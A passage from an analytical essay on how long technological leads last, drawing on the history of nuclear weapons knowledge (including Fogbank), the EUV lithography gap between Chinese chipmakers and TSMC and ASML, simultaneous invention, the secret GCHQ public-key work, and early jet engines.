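| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Very little, though Soviet experts trained thousands of nuclear engineers |

France apparently had no help with design and took as long as Britain. These countries also differed in money, industry and urgency, and each had to produce its own fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long the design work alone would take.

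The case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. When it opened in September 1952, its staff could read Los Alamos's reports and use fissile material from the national stock. But few of them had ever designed a bomb, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. The delay was partly a result of ambition, because Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos.

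The first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian tests all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong version of their view. North Korea's first test largely failed, but it came after their paper.

Pakistan is the best-known case of a country reportedly receiving a complete, proven design. American officials said the design came from China and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, adds that in 1982 China reportedly also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this help sped Pakistan up very little. This account rests on news reports and unnamed officials, so it is weaker evidence than the British case.

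### Fogbank

The United States has already had to relearn how to make one warhead material. Fogbank is the codename of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry. American plants made it in the 1980s. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) reports that the old plant was gone by the end of the 1990s, so refurbishing the W76 required a new one.

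The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, had planned to produce the first refurbished W76 in September 2007. It did so in September 2008, after spending $69 million on problems with Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the explanation from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

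Poor management also contributed to this apparent small uninvention. The NNSA had a plan for this very risk but failed to carry it out properly. The Arms Control Association mentions an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and weak oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the auditors' report as suggesting that bad planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people. The NNSA, in an account the Center published, says that retirements made the job harder, but that it has since solved every problem and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

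These readings were partly political. Some people had cited the trouble with Fogbank to argue that the United States needed new warheads because it could not keep remaking the old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written from the disarmament side, uses a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal to argue the opposite, since the laboratories recovered the process once they gave it some priority. The technical explanation apparently involved an impurity. If the original makers had never noticed that it mattered, better records and retired staff would not have helped much.

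The one-year delay measures only how far the NNSA missed its schedule. Relearning the process must have taken longer, because the schedule had already allowed some time for it.

### Knowledge that changes

When the United States stopped nuclear testing in the early 1990s, weapons designers lost their main way of checking their judgement. People whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that during an earlier voluntary halt, from 1958 to 1961, staff increasingly trusted their calculations, especially once some senior colleagues had left. A later underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. Several feared that colleagues would soon be approving weapons on the basis of very little data.

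The United States responded with stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments to keep existing warheads reliable. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* describes how the laboratories agreed to give up testing if they could keep the same resources. The budget began at $4.5 billion a year and has grown to more than $8 billion.

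The sociologist Benjamin Sims objects that the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is spread across many specialties and changes rather than vanishes, which fits this history well. A designer who retires leaves behind metallurgists, machinists, programmers and experimenters who each know part of the job. People who learn their judgement from simulations will know different things from people who watched tests, but they will still know a good deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews partly support Sims, because the designers described judgement as held by a community, with senior staff reviewing everyone's proposals. Spreading knowledge this widely makes it less likely to disappear entirely, but it also creates more places for a gap to open unnoticed, as one did with Fogbank.

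Stewardship doesn't refute step 3, though, because its purpose is to prevent a break in the work, and that costs billions of dollars a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still describes preserving and sharing weapons knowledge as important work. Manufacturing is a better example of a real break. TIME reports that the United States let its skilled workforce dwindle and went three decades without making new warheads. By the time of the Biden administration, the government had spent about $5 billion overhauling the old facilities at Los Alamos, and the laboratory was recruiting nationwide. A pause of roughly one generation made the work expensive to restart, even though the design laboratories stayed open throughout.

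### A crude weapon needs less skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede several points that weaken step 4. Everyone now knows that the bomb is possible, which the wartime Soviet government had doubted. A country can also pick up relevant skills from nuclear power or from conventional military work. And all the well-documented programmes treated their first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal, so somebody who wanted only a crude weapon might manage with much less.

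How much less is unclear, because as far as anyone knows nobody has tried. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who had the fissile material could build a crude weapon with readily available equipment and knowledge. He was more cautious in a later analysis he co-authored, arguing that even a terrorist group with the material would need experts in several fields. The Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus describes, supports his earlier view only as far as producing a design on paper.

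Buyers can also replace some skills with equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and now requires a machine and some training. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq bought a great deal of foreign equipment and relevant computer programs, but by 1991 still had no settled weapon design and too few people skilled in weapon design and uranium enrichment. Saddam Hussein's officials ran the programme so badly, however, that poor management may explain its difficulties better than a lack of tacit knowledge does.

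The history of the hydrogen bomb is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, three took less time than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later weapons.

### Could disarmament last?

More recent work on disarmament sets a goal short of completely forgetting how to build the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a spectrum based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components and the factories. Further along, it gives up all its means of producing weapons. Further still, it might accept limits on civilian nuclear power, since reactors and fuel plants would make it easier to rearm.

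Ritchie treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Holding this network together takes constant money and effort, so a government could deliberately dismantle it and let the skills erode. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state would probably succeed in rearming if it were determined enough and ignored the time and cost, so the practical aim is to make rearming slow and difficult. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly hoped that if rebuilding took long enough, other countries might detect it before it succeeded.

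An opinion piece in Common Dreams doubts that the world must forget how to make nuclear weapons to get rid of them, because people often abandon useless or dangerous technologies while still knowing how to make them. That seems right about technologies nobody wants any more, but it is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, which a frightened government might suddenly want back.

### How much time unwritten skill adds

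The need for tacit knowledge has probably added at most a few years, and possibly much less, to the time a capable, well-funded state takes to replicate nuclear weapons. With everything else provided, Livermore needed two and a half years to get a successful test, even though it had chosen a harder task than copying. The entire Soviet crash programme took four years, including the mines, reactors and plants. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, meaning that a programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer.

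Designing the bomb adds no delay if the design is finished before the fissile material is ready. Skill at building and running the plants that produce this material matters more, because every mistake there delays the material. If a state could buy fissile material, learning to design and build the weapon could instead account for most of the delay.

While the leader keeps working, a rival's lag depends on how fast the rival learns, not on whether an established nuclear power could forget what it knows. A country that has lost a skill may still have old drawings, test results, working examples and retired staff it can consult. How much it loses depends on how long the work stops and who leaves in the meantime. A newcomer usually starts with less, but it may have excellent engineers and strong reasons to hurry. The trouble with Fogbank is therefore a poor guide to how long a rival would need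 to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union's four years show little about how quickly a disarmed country would forget.

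## Why do leads in chip manufacturing last so long?

A government that wants nuclear weapons may be satisfied with a few dozen that work. A chipmaker has to produce millions of working chips at a price customers will pay, and by the time a follower manages it, the leader is usually selling something better.

Chips are made on thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers. The factory coats a wafer with light-sensitive material, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern into the surface, adds or removes other materials, cleans and measures the result, then repeats the process for the next layer. A leading-edge chip needs hundreds of these steps and may contain billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Each wafer spends months in the factory and carries many copies of the same chip. The share of those copies that work is called the yield.

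### How small errors add up

Suppose a process has 500 steps. If each step ruins one in every hundred chips that reach it, the yield is 0.99^500, or less than 1%, so a rival with that failure rate would have almost nothing to sell. If each step ruins one chip in a thousand, the yield is about 61%, and if each ruins one in ten thousand, it is about 95%.

An experienced engineer can raise yields quickly. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives the example of Liang Mong Song, who worked at Samsung and at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the industry. He then joined SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which makes chips that other firms design. There he raised the yield of one process from 3% to 95% in less than a year. In the 500-step example, that would mean cutting the average loss per step from about 0.7% to 0.01%.

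Unlike in the example, a few steps usually cause most of the losses. A fault may also show up only much later, when another step looks like the cause. Engineers learn to trace such faults by running wafers, which is why experienced engineers are so valuable. In 2021 a Georgetown University research centre surveyed seven industry experts on what China needed to make its own chipmaking equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. The sample was small, but Liang's story fits their answer.

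Large chips are harder to make than small ones because each has more area for a defect to land on. If defects fall at random and 70% of small phone chips work, only about 12% (0.7^6) of chips six times as large, about the size of many AI chips, will work.

The leader also gets the most practice. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) notes that production is a major source of new ideas for research and development. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC had $8 billion in 2024, so TSMC has far more wafers to learn from and more money to spend on the next process.

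A new generation of chipmaking process arrives every two or three years. Chipmakers name each generation in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, although the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in 2025. A follower that takes four years to match each generation will stay about two generations behind.

### What an EUV machine does

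Lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on a chip, is one of the hardest steps to copy. Finer patterns fit more transistors on the chip. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explains that older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at wavelengths such as 193 nm. Immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of water under the lens to focus the light better. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print finer patterns in fewer steps.

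Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is very hard to make and handle. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), an EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into plasma at 200,000 °C. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The German firm Zeiss takes months to produce these mirrors. The most advanced machines weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. Low and colleagues count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers to ASML.

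Commercial development began in 1997, when an American consortium formed to work on EUV. ASML joined in 1999, had a working prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines from 2006. TSMC and Samsung first used EUV commercially in 2019, and TSMC's 5 nm process followed in 2020, 23 years after the consortium formed. Developers spent much of that time finding out what worked. ASML, for example, tried xenon as the plasma source before turning to tin. It could afford to keep going for so long only because its future customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in it. The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon, once strong in lithography, never made EUV profitable.

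### Owning a machine and building one

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all own EUV machines, but none of them can build one. As with a captured engine, taking the machine apart would reveal the shape of a mirror but not how to polish it. ASML couldn't build an EUV machine alone either, because it depends on two German firms, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. ASML bars its core suppliers by contract from selling EUV components to anyone else. It also owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and in 2013 it bought the firm that made its light sources.

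The older immersion DUV machines are a good test of how much having a machine helps rivals copy it. ASML shipped its first in 2004. China had been trying to build its own DUV machine since 2002, and its chipmakers imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 alone, so Chinese engineers had plenty of examples to study. Yet Chinese firms began producing immersion machines only in 2026, about 22 years after ASML. Part of the delay was commercial, since no chipmaker wanted an inferior machine while it could still buy ASML's.

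### SMIC against TSMC

The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. SMIC therefore has to make fine patterns with DUV machines. It prints lines far enough apart for DUV light, coats their sides with another material and removes the original lines. The remaining coatings form twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open one of SMIC's newest chips and found transistor parts about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing twice.

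Every halving adds steps, and something can be misaligned at each one. In the earlier example, 100 extra steps with the same loss per step would cut the yield from 61% to 55%. The extra steps also keep the wafer in the factory longer.

| Generation | TSMC begins production | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | By 2022; in a Huawei phone in 2023 | About 4 years |
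| 6 nm (a denser version of 7 nm) | 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | No viable yield as of June 2026 | At least 6 years |

SMIC's second 7 nm process is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC's latest process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Its measured transistor density is a generation below 5 nm, although it is sometimes counted as 5 nm-class. Ahmad and Wagner found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's 6 nm process and about 138 million for its 5 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also reports that N+3 is well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

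Comparable performance takes more than density. In one layer, N+3 packs wires closer together than Intel's newest processors do, but the Kirin chip made with it is far less efficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin's fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on whole-number calculations using 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs. SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm yields, so outsiders can't tell how much of that output it has to throw away.

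SMIC could probably advance further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think one more generation could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but would be harder, slower and more expensive to develop than the last. Experts quoted in Stokel-Walker's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (2026) doubt that further advances would be worth the expense.

The Chinese state has been willing to spend heavily on chipmaking. Its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 and raised roughly $50 billion in its first two phases. The third phase has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is a stated target. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on chipmaking equipment in China will rise from $44 billion in 2026 to almost $61 billion in 2028.

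### China's own machines

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's machines. People with knowledge of the project said it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. It uses parts salvaged from old ASML machines and components from Nikon and Canon. The optics are its weakest point, because the team has not been able to get mirrors like Zeiss's.

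About 100 recent graduates spend their days taking lithography components apart and putting them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. This looks like an attempt to acquire tacit knowledge.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Neither date is a forecast of commercial production. ASML shipped demonstration machines 13 years before anyone used EUV commercially. Low and colleagues take ASML's history as their guide and estimate the commercial date in two ways:

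- ASML and its partners needed 23 years from the start of commercial development to 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038. Adding them to 2021, when the serious effort began, gives 2044.
- The Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers reached 5 nm production 12 to 14 years after those, which would put China there between 2037 and 2039.

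Both estimates assume that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did, but the Soviet bomb programme shows how much time a follower can save by skipping false starts. China already knows that tin works. It also has experienced recruits, stolen documents and a government that doesn't need the project to make a profit. But ASML had Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already among the best in the world, and TSMC to test its machines, while China's suppliers and chipmakers are less experienced. Low and colleagues offer their dates as a starting point to adjust. They say better AI is one thing that could speed up the engineering, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

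The same method led to a forecast that Chinese immersion DUV machines would be in large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. About a month later, news broke that a state-backed Shanghai company was already producing immersion machines, with the first due at SMIC and two other chipmakers that year (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). The forecast could still be right, because it was about commercial 7 nm production at scale. The company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes around 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). Still, UBS analysts cited by TrendForce now expect high-volume production of these machines within two to five years, which makes the mid-2030s look a bit late. They think a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

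In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made and would be on the market in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean specialists who suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions are useless. One of them recalls that a Chinese DUV machine attracted attention a few years earlier but, as far as he knows, never reached mass production. The new source's power is reportedly 15 watts. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source and sees no remaining obstacle to manufacturing it, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

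### Followers that did catch up

Chip manufacturing has changed leaders several times, so its leads can be overcome. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Japanese companies matched American firms' spending on research and greatly outspent them on factories. By the mid-1980s, the Japanese companies had a larger market share. The National Academies credit technology transfer from the United States with an important early role, along with support from the Japanese government. Japan also developed its own toolmakers, including Nikon, which by 1988 was delivering the world's first DUV machine for research.

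Samsung started making DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, in 1983, using a design licensed from the American firm Micron. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. American trade restrictions on Japanese chips helped by leaving room for South Korean and Taiwanese ones.

TSMC began in 1987 with technology and money from Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and trailed Intel for about three decades. It moved ahead when Intel's 10 nm process, which was roughly comparable to TSMC's 7 nm, ran into yield problems and arrived about three years late, in 2019. Both firms used DUV machines for these processes, so access to equipment doesn't explain the change. TSMC overtook Intel partly because it had gained a lot of practice making huge numbers of smartphone chips for Apple and others, and partly because Intel had set itself a very ambitious target and missed it.

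These followers all began with legally obtained foreign technology, and they could buy the best equipment of their day and sell to customers in rich countries. SMIC has some of the same advantages, since it has hired people from the leaders and runs on imported DUV machines. But it can't buy EUV machines, and its most demanding customers are nearly all Chinese. Before the controls, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, but now it has to help SMIC learn.

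Japan is the most encouraging precedent for China, since it built both a chip industry and the tools to supply it. But the tools were much simpler then, and Japanese firms could learn openly from American firms. When the industry moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the Japanese toolmakers Nikon and Canon fell behind, although nobody was denying them parts.

### Do export controls help or hinder the follower?

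Some people argue that export controls are backfiring, because Chinese chipmakers had little interest in Chinese equipment until they lost access to foreign equipment. In 2023 an executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run a home-grown lithography machine in its factory. The memory-chip maker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

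The controls have also given SMIC customers who can't buy elsewhere. Its factories ran at almost 94% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, about 91% of it from China. Observers quoted in the state-run Global Times call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At the government's direction, SMIC is also licensing its two newest processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, so sanctions on SMIC alone would achieve less than before.

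Revenue is a poor measure of how far SMIC has caught up. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, points out that Chinese chipmakers earn their money on older kinds of chip, while the gap remains in lithography, precise measurement and the leading edge. SMIC can't make enough chips even at 7 nm. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chip firms than designing the chips. The Big Fund and the national plan to make EUV machines came before the US export controls, so China would have spent heavily on substitutes anyway. But Reuters' sources, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

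The EUV ban seems to have delayed SMIC, perhaps by two years or more. SMIC's lag was about four years both at 14 nm, which it reached before the ban could have mattered, and at 7 nm, which is possible without EUV. If it had been able to buy EUV machines and had kept the same pace, it would have reached 5 nm in about 2024. By late 2026 it was at least two years behind that schedule. Some of this delay might have happened anyway, because each generation is harder than the last. GlobalFoundries, a US-based chipmaker, could buy EUV machines but gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost.

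The two sides are partly talking about different lags. The controls have probably lengthened SMIC's lag behind TSMC in making chips but shortened Chinese toolmakers' lag behind ASML in making machines. Without the ban, SMIC would have had EUV machines years ago and little reason to help develop a worse one in Shenzhen.

How much the United States gains overall from the ban on selling EUV machines to China depends on when China's own machines are good enough for mass production. If that takes until the late 2030s, the ban, which dates from 2019, will have held for nearly two decades. If it happens in the early 2030s, the ban will have held for little more than ten years, and Washington will no longer be able to use access to the machines as leverage. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% to 14% between the first and second quarters of 2026, partly because Chinese buyers were turning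 to domestic suppliers. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would also cut off the immersion DUV machines that Chinese firms can still import. That would make it harder for SMIC to expand its 7 nm production now, but would also give it another reason to tolerate the faults in the Shanghai company's machines while the company learns to fix them.

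## Does simultaneous invention show that shared science shortens leads?

Much of what TSMC and ASML know has never appeared in a journal. In many other fields the underlying science is public, and there are many known cases of simultaneous invention. If simultaneous inventions happen because the inventors read the same papers, a leader whose work rests on public science should expect rivals to catch up soon.

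In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further with the hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones that need explaining are those that only one person made. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), by the law professor Mark Lemley, applies the idea to technology and patents. It argues that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and that the true exceptions often come from accidents or experimental errors.

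Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He admitted that nobody knew how many investigators were enough. Historians can see who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed.

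### A simple model of the gap

Suppose n teams are working on a problem and each succeeds at the same constant rate, r per year. Once one team succeeds, the remaining n − 1 together succeed at a rate of (n − 1)r, so the expected gap between the first and second success is 1/((n − 1)r) years.

If each team would need five years on average, r is 0.2. With two teams the expected gap is 1/(1 × 0.2) = 5 years, and with five teams it is 1/(4 × 0.2) = 1.25 years. Actual gaps would vary a lot around these averages. The chance that a second team matches the leader within a year is about 18% with two teams and 55% with five.

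Public science could shorten the gap between the first and second success by letting more teams compete or by making each team faster. Adding teams brings the second success forward because more of them could achieve it, but it doesn't speed up any particular rival, which still needs another five years on average after the leader succeeds. More teams may therefore end the leader's monopoly early without helping the government that most wants to catch up.

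The model assumes that the teams are equally good, that they work independently and that past work brings a team no closer to success. Because of that last assumption, the expected gap between two teams is five years: when one team succeeds, the other is no better placed than a team that starts that day. This may be a fair description of waiting for a clever idea, but it does not suit an engineering project that moves through stages. If each team instead needs between four and six years, with every time in that range equally likely, the average is still five years but the expected gap is only eight months.

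The gap can be longer than the formula predicts if the teams are unequal, such as when four weak teams are behind a strong one. But if all the teams are waiting for the same missing component, they may finish almost together once it arrives.

### How common is simultaneous invention?

Ogburn and Thomas looked specifically for simultaneous inventions, so their list can't show how common these are. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter started with about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and checked whether others had pursued each one. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The share didn't vary much over time or between kinds of invention.

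Ordinary research has far fewer duplicates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure them. In structural biology, where teams register nearly every protein model before publishing it, more than one team had been working on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patents. But the proteins that looked most important beforehand attracted many more teams. Strategic technologies are important almost by definition, so Potter's sample is probably the better guide to them.

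Even frequent duplication doesn't guarantee a short lead. Clancy calculates that if others have a 10% chance each year of independently discovering an idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is only 12%. The 10% is illustrative, but it implies an average wait of about ten years, longer than the Soviet Union took to match the American bomb.

The counts also depend on what their compilers accept as the same invention. Potter's count, for example, includes Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884, although the rival turbine of 1882 was of a different type. Michaël Bikard, a management researcher, writes that the 1922 list drew criticism, and INSEAD Knowledge says this was because the list was imprecise about what counted as the same invention. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) makes a similar objection to Lemley's argument, saying that the supposedly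 simultaneous inventors did not have the same invention.

In 2020 Bikard published a method that relies less on a compiler's judgement. An algorithm looks for pairs of scientific papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same set of brackets, which suggests that specialists credit both with the same finding. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers. The paired papers tend to have similar text and to be published close together, often back to back in one issue of a journal. This is good evidence that many real duplicates exist, but it doesn't show how frequent they are, because the algorithm detects a pair only if both papers have been cited several times.

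An idea may also be ready long before a working product, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in leads. In 33 of Potter's 105 cases, the rivals had a plausible design or made a serious attempt but never came close to success. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied to patent a device similar to the transistor that Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948. He probably never built one, and the materials of the time would almost certainly have made a working version impossible.

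### What happens when scientists stop sharing

The First World War offers a more direct test of whether shared science leads people to the same ideas. Journals from enemy countries began to arrive more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. In the research Clancy reviews, economists compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the papers' topics grew less alike each year until the war ended.

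The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. Nobody Diaconis had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Both cases suggest that open communication keeps researchers working on the same things. They are weaker evidence of how quickly one side could have matched a particular result if it had tried. War also gave scientists on each side different problems, so losing access to journals may explain only part of the divergence.

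### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared secret key, which a courier might have to deliver. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to scramble a message and keeps a second, private key that unscrambles it. British government researchers worked out this method in secret a few years before American researchers did so in public.

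James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls thinking that secure communication without a shared secret key was obviously impossible until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It described a telephone line on which the listener adds noise to drown out the speaker. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the listener knows what the noise was and can subtract it. Ellis realised that something similar might work for written messages. His 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that it was possible in principle, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

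Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the result. Anyone can use that number to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes, which are very hard to work out from their product.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. The first person secretly picks 7, divides 3^7 by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The second secretly picks 6, divides 3^6 by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The first then divides 15^7 by 17, the second divides 11^6 by 17, and both get a remainder of 8, which is their secret number. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper who has seen only the two messages can't feasibly find the secret number.

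The American dates below come from van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*.

| Step | GCHQ | United States | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | May 1975 (Whitfield Diffie) | GCHQ by 5 years 4 months |
| Practical method using primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman) | GCHQ by 3 years 5 months |
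| Agreeing on a key, as in the example | August 1976 (Williamson's report) | May 1976 (Martin Hellman) | United States by 3 months, going by the documents |
| Digital signatures | Not proposed | May 1975 (Diffie) | United States |
| Disclosure | 1997 | From June 1976 | United States by about 21 years |

The two methods that use primes match. Ellis calls their differences superficial, since Cocks's version is a special case of the American one, RSA. The match in the third row is less clear. Ellis says that Williamson had the idea long before writing it down. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, says he delayed partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, as nobody could prove that the method was secure. By the time he wrote the report, Diffie had described the American version at a conference, so we can't tell from the documents who thought of it first.

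Ellis's 1970 report mentions "remote key setting" as "one very profitable use" of his idea. This counts against Diffie's view, reported by van Oorschot, that Ellis gave no sign there of seeing how useful the idea would be for distributing keys. But GCHQ's researchers did miss digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

The Americans had no access to GCHQ's work, and very little technical writing on cryptography was public. The two groups did share ordinary mathematics and a similar problem. Armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys in the 1960s. In 1973 the US standards bureau publicly asked for an encryption method, which raised the question of how large numbers of strangers would get keys. At least one other American, Ralph Merkle, was already close. In autumn 1974, as a student at Berkeley, he proposed a course project on a slower way of agreeing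 on a key. The instructor was unimpressed and Merkle dropped the course, but he kept working on the problem.

Publication may have sped up the next step, though the evidence is a single comparison. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the Americans took just under two to get from Diffie's idea to RSA. Diffie and Hellman had published the problem, so anyone could try it, whereas Ellis could show it only to colleagues with clearance.

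It also helped that a mathematician could test these methods with small numbers and a pencil. Practical use took longer because the methods required so much computation. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Secure telephones for the US government, one of the first large-scale uses, arrived only in the second half of the 1980s. But slow computers delayed everyone, so they didn't protect GCHQ's lead.

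### Whittle and von Ohain

Testing a jet engine required building one. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a British patent on a jet engine in January 1930 but struggled to find money to build it. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, began working on the idea a few years later and joined the aircraft maker Heinkel in 1936. Potter says Whittle's engine first ran in 1939 and von Ohain's in 1938, but the usual date for both is 1937. Heinkel's jet aircraft flew in August 1939, and the first British one flew in May 1941.

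Whittle had the idea for a jet engine several years before his German rivals, but their jet flew almost 21 months before his. Money and an aircraft company's support seem to explain much of the reversal. Whittle took seven years to get from a patent application to a running engine, so a rival who had the idea later still had plenty of time to catch up.

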